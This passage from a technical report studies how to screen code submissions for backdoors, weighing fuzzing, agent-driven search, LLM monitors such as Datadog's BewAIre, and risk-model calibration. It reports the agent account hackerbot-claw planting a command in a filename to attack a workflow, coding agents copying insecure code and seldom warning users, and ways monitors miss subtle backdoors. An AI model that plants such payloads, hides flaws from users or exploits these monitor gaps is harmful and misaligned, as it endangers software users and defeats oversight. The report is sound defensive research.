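Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to stability and accuracy. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Theori would have finished second without its penalty for wrong submissions. They conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have ranked in the top three.

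A costly daily search that crashes reports no findings, just as a completed search does when it finds nothing. The pipeline therefore has to record that a check ran to the end before anyone treats a lack of findings as a clean result.

To measure how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on each vulnerable harness, with 16 cores for up to six hours and three attempts. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of 40 in C programs and 4 of 23 in Java programs. Triggering many of the Java flaws required inputs with a complicated valid structure, such as an XML document.

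The teams' systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed: 15 of the 30 planted in merged changes (delta scans) and 7 of the 33 planted in whole projects. Zhang and colleagues think the models did better on delta scans because the changes narrowed the search, which would be encouraging for checking submissions. However, the organisers planted different flaws in the two kinds of challenge, so differences between the flaws may explain some of the gap.

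We don't know how much concolic execution contributed, because Zhang and colleagues could rarely trace a success to one technique. They give language models most of the credit for the 22 flaws, because nearly every team used models and few used advanced fuzzing or symbolic methods.

At least two of the 22 were backdoors, one in curl and the other behind a mathematical condition in a Java compression library. This is encouraging but thin evidence. The organisers had labelled these backdoors with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, which a real attacker wouldn't do. They also accepted an input as proof only if it caused abnormal execution, such as a crash, and the "marigold" login backdoor never causes any.

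### Buying more machines

A controlled experiment after the competition tested whether extra computing power could replace the models. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a benchmark of 54 Java flaws, drawn from real vulnerabilities, the competition and flaws the team inserted itself. Jazzer, a standard Java fuzzer, exploited 8 of them with 3 cores and 12 hours per target, and again exploited 8 with 50 cores and 24 hours. Half of the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

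The detection curve has a low ceiling here. The fuzzer never reached 46% of the flaws, and it reached another 39% without producing an input that exploited them.

Team Atlanta then added agents to the fuzzer. One agent writes inputs that reach a security-sensitive operation, such as running a system command, and another tries to turn them into exploits. The agents pass their failed attempts to Jazzer, which sometimes turns them into working exploits. The best version exploited 41 of the 54 flaws, including seven that neither the agents nor the fuzzer could exploit alone. For one of these seven, in Apache ZooKeeper, an agent built an archive that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's random changes completed it.

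| Set-up | Flaws exploited, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Agents with GPT-5-nano, a small model | 27 | $182 |
| Agents with GLM-5, an open model | 35 | $392 |
| Agents with leading 2025 models | 37 to 41 | about $2,400 to $3,100 |

Team Atlanta was testing its own system, partly on flaws from a competition it had prepared for, so the margin may be smaller elsewhere. But the fuzzer gained nothing from 17 times as many cores, and that result doesn't depend on how good the agents are. When coverage has stopped growing on a flagged Java change, spending a few dollars on agent search is likely to be more useful than another night of fuzzing.

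### The cost of the final

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, competition manager Carney put total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025) and Zhang et al. give nearly identical breakdowns by team.

| Team | Machines | Models | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
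| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The rows add up to about $355,500, slightly less than Carney's total, and most of the gap is in model spending. Heavy spending on machines alone did little to raise a team's score. Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish each spent more than Trail of Bits and Theori and finished behind them, although breakdowns make any comparison less reliable.

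Published totals for the planted flaws differ because DARPA corrected its count. Carney's slides list 54 of 70 flaws as found, or 77%, and 43 as patched. According to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers later settled on 63, which raises the share found to 86% and the share patched to 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63. A podcast episode from the following month, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), still uses 70.

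DARPA's best-known cost figure, $152, is the cost per task success, where a success is a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. Carney's slides define it this way, and a DARPA office director says "per successful task" in the podcast. DARPA's news article instead calls it the average cost "per competition task", which sounds like the price of searching one project or change. The arithmetic supports the slides' definition, since seven teams attempting 53 challenges makes 371 attempts, and $359,000 divided by 371 is about $970.

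$152 is low even as a cost per success, because it implies about 2,360 successes. If every team had found, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws and judged all 13 warnings, the total would be only 1,414. The teams also found some real flaws, but the count presumably includes repeated inputs for the same flaw as well. Lacrosse alone generated more than 1,200 inputs for one flaw.

For planning, the safer figure from the final is $970 per change searched, which would come to $485,000 a week for 500 escalated changes. The teams had large budgets and little reason to economise. The later Java experiment cost about $7 per flaw with GLM-5, which suggests that a thrifty set-up can cost far less.

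### Money spent on unreachable code

Fuzzing Brain used up its OpenAI credits in one round because it had assigned workers to code that could never run from the given harness, and the models kept trying to write inputs that would reach that code.

The team solved this by checking reachability first. A static analyser traces which functions the harness can call, directly or through other functions, and the system runs the model only on those targets. The team also stopped hopeless searches early and capped model-driven search at 60 minutes, or 45 once it had a working input. The caps had little effect on the results, because the system found most of its flaws within half an hour.

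A pipeline for submissions should copy this reachability check, but a suspicious change that fails it should stay on hold. The competition gave no points for a flaw that no harness could reach, but in a real product an attacker may get to the same code by another route.

### Theori's funnel

Automated search can also overwhelm reviewers with findings. In July 2026 Theori published a study in which it used its commercial scanner, Xint, on 28 applications that AI agents had written or rewritten. Leano (2026) announced the results in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?*, and Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* gives the details. All the figures are Theori's own.

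The scans produced 8,827 detections, which the scanner reduced to 513 findings by merging duplicates. Theori endorsed 434 of these. Spending two minutes on each raw detection would take one person about seven working weeks, so merging duplicates has to come before human review.

How Theori confirmed the 434 findings is less clear. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the company built proof-of-concept exploits for them, and Xint's diagram labels them as verified that way. But Xint also cautions that the findings are "not exploit-proven" and that nobody ran them as live exploits. The cautious reading is that Theori checked each finding against the source code and wrote down how to exploit it.

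The study looked for accidental flaws, but 11 of the 23 critical findings in the newly written applications were close to backdoors. They were exposed secrets, such as a default key that lets an attacker forge a login session.

### Reading a hit and reading a clean run

A working exploit proves that the program does something it shouldn't, whatever suspicion score the code received, but it has to work when somebody else runs it. Slides by O2 Lab, the group that hosts Fuzzing Brain's code, describe a bug that made the system overwrite successful inputs with failed ones and then submit many that didn't work. The opposite error also occurred in the final, where systems that tested each input only once threw away valid proofs of a flaw that crashed its program only on the second run.

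A pipeline should rerun every claimed exploit several times on a fresh copy of the program, and also run it on the version before the change. If the exploit works on the earlier version too, the flaw is real but the change didn't introduce it. Neither test shows whether a flaw was intentional, so whoever investigates the change has to determine that.

As with fuzzing, the strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on how thorough the search was, and in rare cases it is very strong. If a symbolic executor has covered all three paths of `discount` and the oracle flags none, the function can't break the oracle's rule. With 30 independent branches, an hour at 1,000 paths a second covers only 0.3% of the paths, so a clean run is very weak evidence.

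For other searches, the Java experiment shows roughly how much finding nothing should lower a score. Jazzer exploited 8 of the 54 flaws, and Team Atlanta's system exploited 35 of those that Jazzer missed, for a total of 43. If a flagged Java change has a score of 0.03 and the same rates apply, a night of fuzzing that finds nothing lowers the score only to about 0.026. If both systems find nothing, the score falls to about 0.006. The rates for backdoors could be quite different.

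An agent's statement that it found nothing adds little to the monitor's earlier assessment, since both are a model's opinion of the code. The evidence is the log of which inputs the agent ran and which changed lines they reached.

The table below gives a starting rule drawn from these results. The rows on permissions and on large, scattered changes are based more on judgement than on measurement.

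| Flagged change | Check to run first | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Parser or network code in C with a maintained harness | Ten minutes of fuzzing on the old and new versions | Check patch coverage, then improve the seeds or fuzz for longer |
| Comparison with a fixed string | String search, then fuzzing | Confirm that a run got past the comparison |
| Short condition on numbers, dates or a simple checksum | Concolic execution from the fuzzer's saved inputs | Confirm that the solver answered for every changed branch |
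| Code that needs a valid document or archive as input | Agent search that passes its failed inputs to a fuzzer | Confirm that some inputs reached the changed lines |
| New call that runs a command, opens a file or queries a database | Agent search aimed at that call | Have a person trace what can reach the call |
| Login or permission rules | Agent search on a running copy, with a written rule for who may do what | Have a person review the rule and the change |
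| Large change scattered over many files | Short fuzzing run, then agent search on the most suspicious parts | Ask for smaller submissions |
| Code that no harness reaches | None until someone writes a harness | Treat the change as unchecked |

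## Scoring every submission cheaply

A monitor has only a few seconds and a few cents per change to decide which submissions should get an expensive check. That is enough to measure a change, read it or look up where it came from. The evidence on measuring changes comes from accidental vulnerabilities, while most of the evidence on reading them comes from Datadog's tests on malicious changes.

### Five kinds of monitor

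The sixty-line login change with the "marigold" password looks very different depending on what information a monitor uses.

| Monitor | Information used | Result on the login change |
|---|---|---|
| Change metrics | Size, spread over files, history of those files, author's experience | A small, ordinary edit |
| Code-feature model | Keyword counts, words in the commit message | A few more `if` and `return` statements |
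| Static analyser | Rules for known bad patterns | A warning, if a rule covers fixed passwords |
| Language model | The code and its description | A word that opens every account, in a change described as tidying |
| Provenance check | Account, its past work, signatures, reviews | Depends on who submitted the change |

Most risk models share 14 change metrics, none of which depends on what the code does. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) lists the metrics, which include the lines added and deleted, how evenly the edits spread across files, how many developers have worked on those files and how much the author has contributed before.

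Static analysers examine the code, but Lamb and colleagues point out that they mainly catch known bad patterns. A legitimate change to a permissions model can look exactly like abuse. A language model can also compare the code with its stated purpose. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for spotting mismatches between commit messages and code, gives the example of a malicious commit that added flatmap-stream, a dependency containing a backdoor.

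Provenance checks can cover a whole project as well as one author. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for irregular promotions of committers and superficial review, and tried the method on 66 important Debian packages. A project-level rating can't identify which submission is suspicious, but it can raise the starting suspicion score for every submission to a badly run project.

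### Risk models among ordinary commits

VCCFinder, an early code-feature model, combined keyword counts, change metrics and the commit message to flag commits that introduce vulnerabilities. A live monitor can't compute two of VCCFinder's nine expert features, because they count later changes to the same files and the people who made them. Its developers collected 170,860 commits but trained and tested it on only 1,258, all of which had either introduced or fixed a vulnerability.

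That choice of data made such models look much better than they were, because nearly all the commits in a real project do neither. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight models on the video software FFmpeg and seven of them on the Linux kernel, first on the usual selected data and then with ordinary commits included. They measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged commits that are vulnerable, as the threshold loosens until the model has flagged every vulnerable commit. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of vulnerable commits in the data.

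| | FFmpeg | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable share of all test commits | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Average PR-AUC, selected commits only | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| Average PR-AUC, all commits | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Best model's PR-AUC, all commits | 0.134 | 0.031 |

The best model on Linux was still about five times better than chance. But two deep-learning models that had excelled on the selected data did no better than chance on Linux, and the usual remedies for unbalanced data didn't help.

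A monitor that allocates machine time needs only a useful ranking, and the evidence on ranking is more encouraging. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained 840 models on Linux and OpenSSL and measured what share of vulnerable commits they found when an inspector could look at only the top 5% to 20%. With the best-labelled fixes, the models found 38% on average. Random picks would have found about 11.5%, the average inspection budget. An old-fashioned risk model therefore finds roughly three times as many accidental vulnerabilities as random sampling.

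Even that figure depends on uncertain labels. Public vulnerability records typically don't identify the commit that introduced the flaw. The Linux project recommends that developers name it in each fix, but for other projects researchers usually find the fix and trace its lines back through the history. Two automated ways of finding the fixes in OpenSSL agreed on only 16 commits, while each picked more than 100 that the other didn't. Training data also usually contains the flawed code as it was just before the fix, when other developers may have edited it several times. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained only on such code perform poorly on vulnerabilities as first written, the form a monitor must score. Adding early versions to the training data improved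 detection.

### BewAIre's two stages

Datadog's monitor, BewAIre, uses language models in both of its stages. The first stage is a filter that runs on every change. According to Doutre and colleagues, a cheap model receives the edited lines and a simple prompt, and labels the change "suspicious" or "benign". If a change is too long, the system splits it into pieces, preferably at file boundaries, and treats the whole change as malicious if any piece is classified that way.

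A benign verdict ends the process. A suspicious one starts a tool-using agent with a stronger reasoning model. The agent can read other files, list earlier commits, look up the author's history and check whether a new dependency imitates a well-known one. It can also check whether somebody added suspicious commits and then reverted them to keep them out of the final change.

On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to 0. These figures imply that total errors fell from 18 to 1, so the number of missed attacks stayed at one. This result was likely because the agent never examines changes that the filter has cleared. A two-stage monitor can therefore tolerate false alarms in the first stage but not misses, and Datadog tuned its filter to err toward flagging changes.

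Without tools, the filter accepted web addresses that merely resembled Datadog's own, and a better prompt didn't fix this. The team added an ordinary program that extracts every domain from a change and compares it with a list of likely imitations. The filter now gets the result along with the code.

Doutre and colleagues estimated the cost for software packages, which tend to be larger than pull requests. For a median package of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the filter costs $0.016 and the agent $0.17. If the filter escalates 5% of packages, the average cost is

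$$0.016 + 0.05 \times 0.17 \approx \$0.025.$$

The 5% is an assumption. At 20%, the cost would double to $0.05, still far below the roughly $970 per change in DARPA's final. For a package larger than 90% of the others, the estimate is $0.072. At the median price, scoring 10,000 submissions a week would cost about $250.

### What a curated test set can't settle

All of these accuracy figures are Datadog's own. The malicious examples in its test data are known attacks and simulated ones written by hand or by language models. The collection is reasonable, but many of the known attacks contain an encoded payload or send secrets to an outside address. A high detection rate on this data is weak evidence that the detector would catch a two-line change to a login rule whose only unusual feature is its effect.

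A system can also miss attacks and still have high accuracy when most of the test changes are harmless. Lamb and colleagues reported over 99.3% accuracy for an earlier version, but just over 93.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless changes cleared. If the system cleared nearly every harmless change, it caught only about 87% of the attacks.

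A detector with zero false positives in testing could still raise many false alarms in use. When an event doesn't occur in $n$ trials, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Even if all 690 test changes had been harmless, the true false-positive rate could be 0.43%, or 43 false alarms a week among 10,000 submissions. If one submission a week is malicious, about one alarm in 44 would be real.

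The composition of the test set matters just as much. Lamb and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 0.03% for their earlier version, but the 17 false positives in the later test imply a rate of at least 2.5% before the second stage. The later filter probably flagged submissions more readily, and its test set was probably harder. Still, a team that planned staffing from the first figure could be wrong by a factor of eighty.

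Running the monitor on live submissions without acting on its verdicts gives better evidence about false alarms. Datadog did this for several months while security staff judged each alert. Misses can't be measured this way, because an attack that the monitor clears usually leaves no record. Hamsen and colleagues report that BewAIre did catch a real attacker in February 2026, when it flagged two pull requests from the AI agent hackerbot-claw, the first within seconds.

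### Accidental flaws in agent-written code

A monitor that looks for vulnerabilities will flag many honest submissions, because coding agents often write flawed code by accident. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents. Even these introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, such as injection flaws and file paths that escape their intended folder.

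One cause is copying. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task in repositories that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere. In one experiment, they took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it. They prepared two versions of each project, one where the similar code included the necessary safety checks and one where it lacked them. They then built the project with the agent's code and ran an input known to trigger the old flaw.

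All five models avoided the flaw less often when similar code nearby was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% of attempts to 42%. Warnings about copying bugs, or general advice to write secure code, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

The second experiment had 96 tasks in which three models wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no finished applications present, the share of results that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when those applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. The effect was far smaller than in the first experiment, probably because the agents didn't need to consult the existing code.

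Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models about their flawed C and C++ code. The models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review the code. When asked why they had written it that way, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. They rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its flawed submissions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

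These agents had no instruction to do harm, and their explanations suggest imitation, so a high vulnerability score is weak evidence of intent. Suppose 300 of a week's 10,000 submissions contain an accidental flaw and one contains a backdoor. A perfect vulnerability detector would correctly flag those 300 but could still miss the backdoor if the backdoor breaks no known security rule. The 300 flagged submissions would also use more than half of the week's 500 deep checks.

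Separate scores for vulnerability and malice make sense because a crash oracle suits a suspected memory flaw but not most suspected backdoors.

The results also suggest a low-compute step before escalation, which is to ask the agent whether its own code contains any bugs. This could catch many accidental flaws before they use up machine time. Sun and colleagues asked only about code known to be flawed, though, so they didn't measure how often the question produces false alarms on good code.

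### Turning scores into probabilities

A raw score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of harm. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) found that models for predicting bugs in commits are miscalibrated, meaning their scores don't match the actual frequency of bugs, and that standard corrections don't reliably help.

Part of the error comes from training on data in which half of the examples are bad. In that case, one can correct the odds:

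$$\text{real odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\text{odds among real submissions}}{\text{odds in the training data}}.$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In the Linux test data, about one commit in 171 was vulnerable, which is odds of 1 to 170. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 9 to 170, or a probability of 5%. This correction works only if the model was well calibrated on its training data, so a team should check the result against its own records.

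For accidental flaws, the scores can be checked by counting. If 2,000 past submissions scored between 0.6 and 0.9, and 30 of them turned out to contain a serious flaw, then a submission scoring in that band has about a 1.5% chance of containing one. The count will be too low for bands that nobody inspects closely, but results from the reserved share can help correct this.

Real backdoors are too rare to count. A team can instead plant harmless test backdoors in copies of ordinary changes, score them, and compare the two groups. If $r$ is the assumed share of submissions with a backdoor, the probability $p$ for a band follows from

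$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\text{share of test backdoors in the band}}{\text{share of ordinary submissions in the band}}.$$

The table shows invented figures for a monitor of moderate quality.

| Raw score | Ordinary submissions | Test backdoors | $p$ if $r$ = 1 in 10,000 | $p$ if $r$ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.2% | 40% | 2.0% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.8% | 30% | 0.17% | 1.6% |
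| 0.2 to 0.6 | 8% | 20% | 0.025% | 0.25% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The assumed $r$ changes the probabilities by a factor of about ten but does not change the order of the bands. A team that only checks the top 200 submissions each week can therefore ignore $r$, and in this example those 200 would include 70% of the test backdoors. The bigger uncertainty is whether real backdoors score like the test ones. The sample is also small. With 50 test backdoors, the 10% in the lowest band would be just five cases.

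The same method works for a monitor that gives only a verdict. Datadog's product documentation lists two verdicts, "malicious" and "benign", which amount to two bands.

### Combining monitors

Different monitors make different mistakes, so a combination can outperform each of them. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, SimCom was the best model on both projects, though its lead on Linux was small. It averages the scores of a decision tree based on the 14 change metrics and a neural network that takes the commit message and code as input.

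A team could multiply two monitors' ratios from the formula above if the monitors' errors were independent. Suppose a language model's verdict is 200 times as common among backdoors as among ordinary submissions, and an unusual account history is 5 times as common. The combined ratio would be 1,000, which raises the probability from 2% with the verdict alone to 9% when $r$ is 1 in 10,000. But if the verdict already reflected the account history, multiplying would count the same evidence twice, and the correct probability would still be 2%. Two language models' verdicts can also overlap, because the models may have learned from much the same code.

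With enough labelled examples, a team can fit a simple statistical model to estimate how much each monitor adds. With few examples, it is safer to feed one monitor's findings into another, as Datadog does with its domain check, or to reserve some escalation places for each monitor. Averaging the monitors' scores can hide a backdoor, because the average will be low if one monitor finds strong evidence and four find nothing.

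### Weighing potential harm

Probability alone would rank a change to a report template at 2% above a change to the login code at 0.2%. If a backdoor in the login code would do a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm points the other way:

$$0.02 \times 1 = 0.02 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.002 \times 100 = 0.2.$$

The login change should go first. A rough scale of harm is enough, such as 100 for code that decides who gets access or parses data from the network, 10 for code that handles customer records, and 1 for everything else. Storing the probability and the harm separately lets a team test its probabilities against outcomes and lets a security engineer revise the harm levels, which are judgements.

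A file's location is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A small text-handling function should be scored at the same level as the login code if the login code calls it. Hackerbot-claw's pull requests to Datadog added only a file in a documentation folder, but the file's name contained a command, which an automated workflow executed when it processed the folder's file names. In the second attempt, the command ran 15 seconds after the pull request opened, so a score used only to block merging would have come too late.

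### When the author is an AI

Author experience is a standard change metric, but it is of little use for a coding agent. One bot account may submit work for thousands of people with different instructions, so a long record of good changes is almost no evidence that the next one will be good. A new account can still be a warning sign. BewAIre's agent noted that the hackerbot-claw account was seven days old and had no followers.

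Agent authorship can be hard to establish. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) used a dataset that identifies agent-written pull requests by bot accounts, platform labels and commit metadata, so agent-written code that a person pasted in would probably count as human-written. Bot names can also be false, as in the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used build tool, where the attacker disguised a malicious commit as the work of a well-known update bot. Datadog requires signed commits from both people and bots, which makes this disguise harder, but a signature doesn't identify who gave the agent its task. A team that runs its own agents can record who assigned the task, along with the model version and any outside text the agent read.

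Agent-written submissions also resemble one another. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the 33,596 pull requests in the dataset's curated part, which covers popular projects. When one model writes most of the code, its habits affect thousands of submissions, and a model update can suddenly shift all their scores. The team should therefore check score bands separately for each major agent, and again after each update. Shared habits also help the defender, because when fuzzing or symbolic execution confirms a flaw in one submission, the team can search the same agent's other submissions for the same pattern with almost no extra work.

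## Counting the cost and the delay

Scoring a submission costs a few cents. Escalating it uses machine time, model calls and people's attention, and can delay a merge by hours or days. Most of the measurements below come from fuzzing for accidental bugs, but costs and queues work the same way when a team is looking for backdoors.

### What one check consumes

Someone has to write a harness for each part of the program before it can be fuzzed for the first time. Experts quoted in *The Human Side of Fuzzing* describe a very high barrier to entry for ordinary developers, and several add that fuzzers are hard to combine with build systems.

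Each check builds the changed program with coverage counters and sanitizers, and often replays saved inputs, before the fuzzer starts generating new ones.

The table uses a price of $0.48 an hour for one of GitHub's basic build machines. *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines* (Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the rate at the time. The two minutes per alarm come from the ROSA experiments. The other figures, including $60 an hour for an engineer, are assumptions.

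| Item | How often the team pays | Example cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a harness (one working day) | Once per part of the program | $480 |
| Building and replaying saved inputs (20 machine-minutes) | Every check | $0.16 |
| Fuzzing | Every machine-hour | $0.48 |
| Vetting an alarm (two minutes) | Every alarm | $2 |

Eight hours of fuzzing on this machine would cost $3.84, while vetting seven alarms, the average for a ROSA run, would cost $14. An eight-core machine like the one in those experiments would cost more, but people's time would still be a large part of the total. Agent-driven search adds the cost of model calls, and its total cost ranged from about $7 per flaw in the cheap Java set-up to about $970 per change in DARPA's final.

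### Set-up time and short checks

Once a harness exists, the machine cost of one check is

$$C(b) = F + cb,$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost of set-up, $c$ is the price of an hour and $b$ is the number of hours of fuzzing. Alarms come on top. The ratio of $F$ to $c$ matters because a team that runs many short checks pays $F$ every time. The next table shows how many checks one machine can complete in 24 hours.

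| Fuzzing time per check | With 2 minutes of set-up | With 20 minutes of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 120 | 48 |
| 1 hour | 23 | 18 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 2.9 |

When set-up takes 20 minutes, a machine running ten-minute checks spends only 8 of its 24 hours fuzzing. Cutting set-up to 2 minutes lets the team run two and a half times as many of these short checks, but only slightly more long ones.

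*Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows* (Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in tests of six fuzzers on bugs introduced by code changes. The fuzzers found up to half of the bugs within five minutes, but the results depended significantly on how long each tool took to build and analyse the program, and on its starting inputs.

A team can reuse some of this work across checks. Google's *Running ClusterFuzzLite*, the manual for a fuzzing tool that teams run in their own build systems, recommends a longer scheduled session, such as once a day, to build up a store of inputs. The short check on each change then starts from that store. A separate task saves finished builds so the check can test whether a crash predates the change.

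### Ten minutes per change

CIFuzz, which Google offers to projects in OSS-Fuzz, runs a project's fuzzers on each pull request, for ten minutes by default. According to OSS-Fuzz's *Continuous Integration* page, if the project supplies coverage data, CIFuzz runs only the fuzzers that the change affects. Otherwise it divides the ten minutes among all of them, so a project with 12 fuzzers would get 50 seconds for each.

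CIFuzz reports a crash only if it can reproduce the crash and older builds don't crash on the same input. If it finds nothing to report, the pull request gets a green check mark. As with any crash-based check, passing is only weak evidence that the code has no backdoors.

Klooster and colleagues tested whether longer fuzzing runs find more bugs by running three cooperating fuzzers on nine programs with known accidental bugs. They set time limits from 5 minutes to 8 hours and repeated each run ten times, carrying the saved inputs forward. For some programs, 15-minute runs detected as many bugs as 8-hour runs. Five of the nine did benefit from longer runs, but the largest gain was twice as many bugs triggered for 32 times the fuzzing time. No run found a bug in Lua. Klooster and colleagues recommend 15 minutes per change, plus regular 8-hour runs on the whole project, such as overnight.

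These times may not apply to other languages, since most of the nine programs were in C. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Programming Language Matter?* that fuzzing Python projects reaches more of the changed code but takes longer to detect bugs.

### Builds that fail

OSS-Fuzz also fuzzes its projects continuously, whether or not anyone has opened a pull request. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) report in *Raise or Check?* that OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects in August 2025 and rebuilds each one daily by default.

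If the build fails, there is no new version to fuzz. *My Fuzzers Won't Build* (Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) examined 677 failure logs by hand and identified 25 root causes. Kato and colleagues cite that study's overall failure rate as about 9.41% of builds. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that around 20% of OSS-Fuzz projects are stuck with a failing build. Three of the breakages repaired in that study had lasted more than a year.

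A project can build normally for its developers and still fail under OSS-Fuzz. This happened to the Java library jimfs when an updated code-checking tool needed Java 21 but the fuzzing set-up used Java 17.

At a failure rate of 9.41%, a team that escalates 500 submissions a week would see about 47 failed builds. These would probably have fewer separate causes, because one breakage can stop many builds. Of the 1,820 failure logs that Zhao and colleagues collected, 1,076 were duplicates.

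An AI agent can do some of the repairs. Zhao and colleagues' agent fixed 62 of 128 failures, and a successful repair took a median of 23 minutes and cost an average of $0.33 in model fees. The other 66 failures would still need a person, and the agent's failed attempts also cost money. Someone should also review the successful repairs, as the researchers did before submitting theirs, because a bad repair could remove the suspicious code from the test. Until the build works, an escalated submission is unchecked and should stay on hold.

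### Skipping programs that haven't changed

Many changes don't affect the program that the fuzzer runs. A pipeline can detect these changes by compiling each harness with the code it tests and comparing the compiled program's checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) with the previous version's. If the checksums match, the programs are the same, and fuzzing the new one would only continue the old search.

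Klooster and colleagues compared checksums of compiled fuzzing harnesses across thousands of past commits. On average, 55% of the harnesses were identical to those of the preceding commit. The share ranged from 20% for Lua to 64% for libsndfile and PHP. The method failed on SQLite and libxml2 because their builds insert a timestamp or version number into the file, so every checksum differed. Removing that information would solve the problem.

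Skipping a check saves fuzzing time, but the pipeline still has to compile the harness. If set-up takes 20 minutes, skipping 55% of ten-minute checks cuts the average machine time per harness by 18%, from 30 minutes to 24.5. For eight-hour checks, the same skip rate cuts the average by more than half, from 500 minutes to 236.

An identical compiled file is good evidence that the change added no backdoor to that program, but weaker evidence about the whole submission. Klooster and colleagues note that a configuration change can alter a program's behaviour without altering the compiled file. The file can also stay the same because no harness includes the changed code. If the login code has no harness, adding "marigold" to it leaves every compiled harness identical, and the pipeline skips them all. A team should therefore skip the fuzzing but treat the submission as unchecked unless the team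 knows why the file didn't change. If an unchecked submission has a high suspicion score, a human should review it.

### What a long campaign yields

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects for *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. For each successive session, they calculated the share of projects in which that session found at least one bug.

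| Session | Share of projects with a find |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

A mature project can therefore expect to find a bug in about one session in 46. The high rate at the start comes largely from bugs that were in the code before the project joined, so the table doesn't show how quickly bugs in a new change would be found. It does help with staffing. A company that enrols 100 similar projects on the same day should expect reports from about 36 of them on the first day and 20 on the second, but only about two a day once the backlog is gone.

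Some of those reports will waste people's time. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* classified 13% of the reported bugs as flaky, meaning that the recorded input doesn't trigger them reliably. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed.

Coverage helps identify the sessions worth extending. The number of covered lines had changed in about 80% of sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of sessions that found nothing. Shirai and colleagues recommend setting the length of each session according to the project's fuzzing history and the size of recent changes, instead of using a fixed duration.

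### Where the 324 days go

Even with daily fuzzing, accidental bugs can survive for months. Kato and colleagues cite earlier research on OSS-Fuzz in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, of which only about 2 days typically came after detection. Because nearly all the delay comes before detection, faster patching would hardly shorten it.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* gives a much shorter median of 5 days from introduction to detection. It covers only bugs that OSS-Fuzz could trace to a range of commits, and it measures from the end of that range. The 324-day figure probably includes many old bugs that fuzzing could not have found until the project had a suitable harness. For bugs from recent changes, Klooster and colleagues also cite a median of 5 days but an average of 68, so some new bugs survive much longer than the median.

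An attacker can use a backdoor until someone detects it. These figures all concern accidental bugs, so they don't predict how long a backdoor would go undetected.

### Before merging, after merging or before release

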